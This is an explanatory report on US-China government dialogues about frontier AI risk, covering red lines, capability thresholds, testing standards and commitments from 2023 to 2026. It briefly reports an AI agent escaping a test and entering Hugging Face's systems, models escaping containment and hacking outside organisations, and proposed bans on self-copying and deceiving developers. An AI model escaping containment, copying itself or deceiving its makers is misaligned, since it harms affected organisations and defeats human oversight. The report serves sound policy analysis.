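# Red lines and shared testing standards in government dialogues on frontier AI risk

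## What is a government dialogue on frontier AI risk?

A government dialogue on frontier AI risk is a series of talks between officials from two or more countries about the dangers of the most capable AI models and what to do about them. The officials might compare ways of testing a model before its release, look for uses of AI that they all want to forbid, or agree on whom to call when something goes wrong. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start the best-known dialogue of this kind.

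### Frontier models and why their dangers cross borders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising research and answering chemistry questions, while a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. A model is no longer a frontier model once better ones appear, but it keeps its abilities and any dangers they pose.

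Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, is an example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that the public would not get access to it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this announcement the turning point in the push to restart American-Chinese talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, expected Chinese models to reach similar ability soon, and argued that a model's harm is not confined to the place where it was built. For example, a criminal in Brazil can use an American model against a German bank, and a disease engineered with a model's help can spread from any city with an airport.

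Borders matter even less for an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI does this with its Kimi models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its protections more easily and run it where no one is watching. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so a government that worries about them cannot solve the problem by pressuring its own companies.

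More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies advised on it. The report sorts the risks into three groups, which have become a common reference. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or people's growing dependence on AI for their decisions, come from wide adoption.

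Government dialogues mostly concern malicious use, particularly for weapons and cyberattacks. The harm could be very large, and neither government gains if a terrorist group gets expert help. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, applies the three groups to the American-Chinese talks and calls misuse the most promising area for early cooperation. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, limits misuse to "nonstate actors", whereas Bengio and colleagues include attackers with links to states, who already use AI in their operations. The two governments can hold talks about terrorists and criminals in large part because those talks leave out what the governments might do to each other.

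Governments discuss malfunctions because a country may need another's help with an accident, or may mistake another's accident for an attack. Xiao cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. If the agent had reached a foreign power grid instead, officials there would have had little time to work out whether anyone had sent it. Systemic risks play a smaller part, because a government can do a good deal about schools and jobs without a rival's cooperation. Xiao thinks they may still be the easiest subject politically, and gives child protection as an example.

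### Red lines, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

A red line is a stated limit, agreed by the parties, on what an AI system may do or be used for, such as "No AI model may help a user build a biological weapon". The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates lines on uses from lines on behaviour. A ban on mass surveillance is a line on use because it applies to the people who deploy a system, even though the system may be capable of surveillance. Lines on behaviour govern how the system is designed, for example by requiring it to refuse every request for help with bioweapons, however cleverly the user phrases it.

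Officials can enforce a red line on a dangerous capability earlier than one on a forbidden use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that they can test for the capability before a model goes on sale, but can punish the use only after someone has committed it.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which developers or governments treat a model as dangerous enough to require set precautions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described OpenAI's framework as grading models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Reaching a threshold is allowed, but it triggers a duty, such as tighter security or a pause in release. The terms are used loosely, and Anthropic's policy at that time called some of its capability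 thresholds "red line" capabilities. Thresholds are also mostly defined in words, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes, and two honest testers can disagree about whether a model's ability is "high".

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In an uplift study, for instance, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet, and the difference in their results is the model's uplift. A safeguard is a measure to prevent misuse of a model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology.

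Suppose an evaluation finds that a new model greatly helps novices grow a dangerous virus. The model has reached a capability threshold, so its developer must add safeguards before release. A red line is crossed only if the safeguards fail and the released model still helps a user grow the virus.

### Who is in the room, and whom they can commit

Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track 1 means talks between officials, which the U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines as government-to-government diplomacy through formal channels, such as written documents, meetings and summits. Participants can commit their states only in Track 1 talks, and even then a delegation can promise no more than its instructions allow.

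Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and outside experts, with the officials usually attending in a private capacity. The talks commit nobody, and Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) sees this as their advantage, because officials can set aside their talking points, test an idea on the other side, and report the reaction back home. These meetings can also continue when official talks have broken down.

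Track 2 dialogues include no current officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981, and the participants are typically academics, former officials or, for AI, scientists and company staff. They can speak only for themselves. Their agreements matter only if they reach a government, through a briefing, memo or newspaper article. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and called for red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without human approval, deceive their makers or help to build weapons of mass destruction. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials were enthusiastic but had no obligation to act on it.

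Unofficial tracks are more useful for AI than for a subject like fishing rights. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand frontier models work mainly in companies and universities, while governments have the power to make policy and handle a crisis. Diplomats may therefore have the authority to agree on a test without knowing whether it works.

Authority at the top also does not guarantee action below. After two presidents endorse a dialogue, agencies still have to evaluate models, define thresholds and carry decisions through the ministries. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* describes the result of lacking such agencies as "a channel rather than a process".

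### The steps a channel can climb

The least demanding form of cooperation between governments is to exchange information, with each side describing what it does and neither giving anything up. Singer suggests that American and Chinese experts compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. He would withhold some details, including prompts that extract sensitive data from a model and any specialist biological knowledge that developers have fed into one.

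Under an incident-warning arrangement, one government undertakes to tell the other promptly about a serious AI event. In September, Lim and Kok (2026) reported on a proposal of this kind for incidents that threaten national security, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The proposal was still a plan in November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* covered a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

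In a parallel commitment, each side makes a promise for its own reasons, and neither promise depends on the other. In 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander read it, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each side decided its own policy. Because each government already wanted to keep such a promise, it needs no inspectors, but it may also change very little.

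Common test methods require more technical work, because both sides must run the same kind of evaluation in the same way for each to interpret the other's results. Singer compares this to crash tests for cars, but notes that the comparison is limited because developers update models after release and users discover abilities that nobody had tested. In November 2024, several governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to build shared testing practices of this kind, but China was not a member.

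Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's test results or approvals as good enough for its own purposes, much as a country might allow the sale of a car that passed its crash test abroad without testing it again. This goes further than agreeing on a common method, because each government has to trust the other's testers as well as the test.

The heaviest form is a binding agreement, which creates legal duties and usually some way of checking them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers, and shows how far one could go. Each party would promise never to develop AI far beyond human ability, would stop anyone else from doing so on its territory, and would accept verification. (The Trump administration has since September 2026 used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so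 the word in an American document need not mean what it means in this draft.)

The order is only rough. Governments can warn each other of accidents without agreeing on a test, and a red line could appear in a parallel statement or a treaty. But mutual recognition makes little sense between governments whose tests measure different things.

Commentators disagree about how ambitious the American-Chinese channel should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious at this stage. They would limit the channel to exchanging technical practices, with red lines coming later, if at all, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

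The main question is whether small exchanges build that trust. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. This precedent is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete, but weaker evidence that modest technical talks grow into larger commitments, because both sides already had a strong reason to fear such an accident.

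### Two governments or many

The plainest argument for talking in pairs is that so few countries build frontier models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, pass on. Two governments thus have jurisdiction over, very roughly, nine tenths of the largest machines. (Computing power is an imperfect stand-in for influence, since a copy of an open-weight model can run on far smaller ones.)

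Small meetings also suit the subject, because officials will not describe a weakness in their banks' software to 193 delegations. All the members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and some participants in a later discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, found the debate there abstract. Talks between two rivals can also give each side information about the other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials' view that such talks give Washington a look at Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably learns the same about the United States, which gives each side a reason to hold back.

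Smaller multilateral groups usually include the United States or China, but not both. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, and 29 countries have signed up to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Outside the UN and a few summits, a bilateral channel may be the only place where American and Chinese officials discuss frontier risk face to face.

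A deal between Washington and Beijing excludes other countries, which would suffer from an engineered epidemic or a failed payment system without having had a say in the rules. Their priorities also differ. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, and a bilateral deal gives those countries no such chance.

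*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that many middle powers regulate how people use AI but have few rules about what a model can do. A red line that two AI powers defined by capability would therefore have little basis in those countries' laws.

Advocates of bilateral talks mostly present them as a beginning. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the channel growing into a network of specialist officials from many countries, without regulatory powers. Singer wants the United States and China to lay a foundation for other countries, citing physical security at biological laboratories as an example. An agreement between the two would not improve security at a laboratory in a third country until that country's government also adopted it.

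## What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to open a channel for AI incidents. They have not published a shared capability threshold, a common test, or a common red line on biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

The strength of a commitment depends partly on how the governments recorded it. In a joint statement, both sides negotiate the wording and publish the same text. For AI, the US and China have mostly used weaker forms. After a meeting, each government writes its own summary, called a readout, or a fact sheet listing the results, and officials describe the meeting at press briefings and on television. These accounts can be accurate, but the other government has not approved the wording, and its officials may remember the conversation differently.

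### The Biden talks, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, dates the official dialogue from this meeting, when the two countries recognised that they needed formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. The first session took six months to arrange. In April 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed on five points of consensus, listed by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World. They announced the AI dialogue under the third point, as part of a broad effort to get officials talking again that also included consultations on maritime affairs, consular matters and the Asia-Pacific.

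The U.S. and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, supported by the agencies that usually deal with AI, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. It reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led for Washington and sent senior officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technologies.

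Geopolitechs infers from this that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, China could count a polite meeting as a success, but the United States needed the talks to change something.

The talks between the United States and China changed little. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Each side also raised a complaint that the other delegation was badly placed to settle. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially export controls on chips. They also disagreed about the wider goal. China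 wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with rules based on broad consensus, while the United States was wary even of the words "rules" and "standards".

The governments later agreed to a second round, but did not hold it before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about restarting the talks and more interested in chip controls. The quarrels at Geneva probably only partly explain the stall. The American election was six months away when the Geneva talks took place, and an administration near the end of its term cannot promise much about the next term.

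Biden and Xi reached one substantive understanding at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both governments saw a need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time that leaders of the two countries had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

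The sentence covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the steps before it. A military could still let an AI system sort satellite data, identify an apparent missile attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to choose would formally remain in control but rely almost entirely on the system's output. The two governments also did not define human control or give each other a way to check it.

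Even so, the Lima sentence is the nearest thing to a red line that the two countries have affirmed in writing, and it limits what the governments themselves may do with their nuclear arsenals. This is a little surprising, because most advocates of cooperation expect the first agreements to concern terrorists and criminals. The two presidents probably started with nuclear weapons because the subject is familiar and neither military wanted to hand over the launch decision, whereas a line on misuse requires someone to define what counts as a dangerous answer from a model.

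### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the technology issues. The clearest official statement came on 19 May, after Trump had gone home, when the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question at the daily press briefing. He said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI. The Chinese government published his answer on gov.cn.

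The White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump answered, "That could be." He said it was hard to put guardrails on a technology while competing over it, then added that "we want to have some guardrails". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was much more definite on CNBC, saying the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

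Guo had described a dialogue, Trump had spoken of a possibility, and Bessent had described a protocol aimed at misuse by outsiders. Only the dialogue appeared in the governments' written results in September. Bessent's protocol would have been the first American-Chinese undertaking aimed at such misuse, but the September passages on AI contain nothing like it.

Planning took most of the summer. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five anonymous sources, that the two governments intended to meet in September, with Bessent leading the US side. The meeting would be their first official AI dialogue under Trump, but the date, participants and agenda were still undecided.

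Each side had a flattering explanation for the talks. Bessent had told CNBC in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted the meeting because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. These accounts contradict each other, but both are convenient, because a government that says it is winning can meet its rival without appearing to ask for help.

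On 20 September the US and Chinese economic teams met in New York. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the US team with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting. It is almost entirely about trade and ends with one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

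According to American reporting, Bessent concentrated on setting up a communication channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The warning channel was thus at least partly an American idea, and within a week both governments listed it among their results.

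By 2026, finance and trade negotiators had replaced the diplomats and national security staff who ran the 2024 talks in Geneva. This has advantages, because He and Bessent are far more senior than the heads of a foreign ministry department, and they already meet often. But they also negotiate over tariffs and farm purchases, so either side could hold up progress on AI to gain something on trade. Neither man's office tests models. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does that work, and a serious exchange on testing would need its staff or people with similar expertise.

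### Two texts from the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

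Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese government's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. AI is the seventh of its eight items.

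| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
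| Name of the technology | The presidents agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The passages are so similar, apart from the names, that officials very probably negotiated one text and each side then edited it. They are therefore stronger evidence of a real agreement than the scattered remarks in May, and their remaining differences look deliberate.

The most visible difference is the name. The Korea Times reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House said that Xi had accepted the new term, and American outlets repeated this, including CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and contains no agreement about terminology. Chinese officials have also kept using "AI". A few days after the summit, a spokesperson spoke of an "inter-governmental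 dialogue on AI", in the words of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

For now the two names cover the same systems, since the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The difference could matter if lawyers ever had to interpret the texts. Sputnik translated the American term into Chinese as *chaoji zhineng*, an ordinary expression for AI beyond human ability. Someone who read "SI incident" in that sense would think the channel excluded nearly everything that could go wrong with today's models, a problem that China's wording avoids.

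The omissions matter more than the name. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what the two sides would have to tell each other. Stan calls the dialogue "regular", but the published passages fix only one further exchange, with no schedule after it. They also do not settle who will attend or whether the talks will deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of models. "Risks and benefits" is broad enough for all of these and requires none of them. (How a warning channel might work in practice is a large question of its own.)

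The Chinese list ends with a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is not about AI, but it could matter if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid. The officers on duty might well hear of the break-in before any treasury official, and they would need their own line to the other military.

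Within weeks it was clear that the governments still had different goals for the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Wang Yi called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards". This is almost the same disagreement as in Geneva two years earlier, before the change of American administration. Officials can still share information about tests or accidents, but the disagreement makes it harder to turn what they learn into common rules.

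### November 2026: a speech, a summit and an interview

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's agenda on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

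Testing before release is the most technical subject that any official has publicly linked to these talks. It would be a modest start, well short of what the United States and Britain do as allies, because neither side would have to show the other any results. Bessent was also only describing an expectation. The written record of his remarks comes from one government, and the September texts contain no promise about testing.

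He also said either side should be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Trump publicly rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according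 to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

It is unclear from the public record whether the exchange due in November took place, partly because it is unclear what the governments meant by "next exchange". The Korea Times suggested in September that the phrase referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between the two leaders counts, the exchange happened. If the phrase meant a working session in which officials compared their methods of testing models, there is no public confirmation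 of one. The governments could have held such a session privately, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that they did not. But outsiders cannot judge the dialogue's progress without knowing which meetings were part of it.

A day later, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military uses of AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to the Reuters account carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

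There is no text to consult, so Bessent's exact words in the interview matter, and he described the understanding in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

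These are quite different promises. Suppose a ship's defences detect an incoming missile and an AI system fires at it within a second. Under the first version, a human would have to take part in that decision, which could make the defence useless. Under the other two, the system could probably fire by itself, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who examines each target or one who approves an entire campaign in the morning and leaves the rest to software.

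The 2026 understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima in 2024 because it covers conventional forces, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The White House published a statement of the Lima understanding, while the evidence for the 2026 one is an American official's recollection of a private conversation. The Chinese phrase that Thorbecke reports is consistent with Bessent's account, but it is a general statement about AI and does not confirm a rule about military operations. The presidents could settle the matter by publishing one sentence, perhaps at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters expected them to meet again.

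### China's talks with other governments

China has also discussed AI with governments that are not competing with it for the lead in the field, and some of the resulting texts are more detailed. In November 2023, two weeks before Biden met Xi, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, the European Union, France, Singapore and many others. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The declaration is more specific about these risks than the texts the United States and China have agreed between themselves. However, it set no limits and did not require anyone to test models or report accidents.

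The European Union and China discussed AI regulation in September 2023, at a regular meeting on digital policy that also covered data flows and the safety of goods sold online. On 6 May 2024, eight days before the Geneva talks, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance during a visit by Xi. They endorsed safe and trustworthy AI and supported the United Nations' work on the subject, and China said it was willing to take part in the AI summit that France was preparing for 2025. The United States and China produced no joint text at Geneva. The French-Chinese declaration was easier to write, because France could accept a central role for the United Nations and neither country had to reveal anything about its models.

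More recently, China has sought AI partners mainly among poorer countries. Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. These partnerships give Beijing another way to pursue the global rules that Washington will not discuss, so it need not press for them in the bilateral dialogue.

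Between the United States and China themselves, the commitments up to the end of November 2026 are these:

| Commitment | Date | Written or spoken | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI | November 2023 | Written | Meet. The Geneva session in May 2024 fulfilled it. |
| Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Written, in a White House announcement | Keep a human in charge of the decision. No definition and no means of checking. |
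| Start a new government dialogue on AI | May 2026 | Spoken; the Chinese government published its spokesperson's answer | Meet, with no date or agenda. |
| Establish the AI (or SI) dialogue | September 2026 | Written, in two separate texts | Exchange views once more, by or in November 2026. |
| Establish a channel for AI (or SI) incidents | September 2026 | Written, in two separate texts | Set up the channel. No stated duty to report any particular event. |
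| Exchange best practices on testing models before release | 10 November 2026 | Written, in an American speech only | Nothing. Bessent described an expectation. |
| Involve humans in military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent | Unclear. His versions range from all military decisions to major operations only. |

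## What would a common red line have to say?

A common red line would have to specify whose conduct it governs, what it forbids, what evidence would show a breach, and what happens after one. The sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States and China affirmed in 2024 specifies only the first two. Most published proposals for AI red lines also leave at least one of the four unspecified.

### The parts of a red line

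Some person or organisation has to be accountable for a red line such as "No AI system may help to build a biological weapon", because a model cannot sign an agreement or pay a fine. This could be the developer that trained the model, the company that runs it for customers, the user who typed the request, or the government with authority over all of them. In an agreement between states, governments make the promise, but companies would do most of what this one requires, so each government would also need a way to make its companies comply.

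A red line can forbid an outcome, a use or a capability. An outcome might be an epidemic engineered with a model's help. Everyone opposes that, but by the time there is evidence of a breach, people are already dying. A use is something a person does with a model, such as asking it how to make a virus spread more easily. A capability is what the model could help someone do, whether or not anyone asks.

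Claude Mythos shows how far apart uses and capabilities can be. Suppose two governments had banned models that can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Mythos would have been over that line before anyone outside Anthropic had touched it. Now suppose they had instead banned the use of AI to break into other people's computers. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could strengthen their own defences. MacCarthy and Schonander put this group at 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026, and its members could use the model all day without breaking the ban. (The reverse also happens. A criminal who writes a scam email with a feeble old model crosses a line on use, although the model is far below any capability threshold.)

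A red line on capability can stop a dangerous model before its release, but it may also keep defenders from using the model. A red line on use keeps helpful models available, but it depends on somebody noticing the misuse, so by itself it gives little protection when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

A red line on a capability has to be worded precisely enough to test, because the evidence for it comes from evaluations, whereas evidence of a forbidden use comes from company records, police work and intelligence. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends starting with behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then studying the cases in between until little doubt remains. This is fairly easy for a ban on AI systems copying themselves, because copying is an identifiable action. It is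 much harder for a ban on "power-seeking", which might or might not cover a model that requests more computing power to finish a user's task.

A common red line also has to assign the burden of proof. The essay puts it on developers, as regulators do with operators of nuclear plants, and concedes that the makers of many current language models probably could not meet it. Testers cannot try every trick a user might, and nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to rule out the failures that testing misses. If governments required proof that a model will never cross a line, they would keep nearly every frontier model off the market. Governments that don't want that will have to accept a test with a pass mark, and therefore some risk.

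A breach could lead to extra safeguards, a delayed release, a warning to the other government or a complete halt. The choice among these affects where officials can draw the line. They can accept a low threshold if reaching it only means more tests, but they will want strong evidence before they stop a company from selling its main product.

### Four published texts

The best-known list of AI red lines is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing held by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. Two months later, 16 companies made voluntary promises about severe risks, recorded in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research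 institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk framework, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. That September, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed.

| Text | Whose conduct | What it forbids | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | "AI systems", with developers carrying the burden of proof | Mostly capabilities, including substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | Developers' tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs | Countries whose rules fail an international audit lose access to global markets |
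| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that sign | Developing or releasing a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | The company's assessment, with outside testers "as appropriate" | More safeguards or, in the extreme, no development or release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, July 2025 | Developers that adopt the framework | Unacceptable outcomes, such as easier access to harmful biological agents | Benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions | Possible limits on development or release |
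| Global Call, September 2025 | Governments, which would then bind developers and users | Negotiators decide; the examples include both uses and capabilities | Audits by national regulators and an international body | Severe penalties under national law |

In the Beijing statement, the IDAIS signatories called for an absolute ban on AI systems that could carry out, by themselves, cyberattacks causing heavy financial losses or similar harm. Models very probably have that capability now. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, refers to models that escaped containment and hacked outside organisations that year. The statement had no effect on those models because no government had adopted it.

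The scientists have since moved from bans towards thresholds that trigger precautions. They discussed enforcement in Venice in September 2024, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London in April 2026, they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capabilities. A model that reached one would be tested before release, and its release would be delayed if necessary. This is less ambitious than a ban, but a government could carry it out. Their text appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an announcement by AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University. The signatories wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

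The companies at Seoul, later joined by others for a total of 20, chose their own thresholds, so each could define an intolerable risk differently. They also promised to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments had joined, which could help negotiators. If the US and China agreed on a red line, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) would already have promised to respect it, though only voluntarily. Leading companies have also published safety frameworks, but the Global Call's organisers note that the definitions of critical capabilities in these frameworks still need harmonising.

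Governments have made less progress on shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations meeting in Seoul would develop them, including for AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's view that the world still urgently needs shared thresholds.

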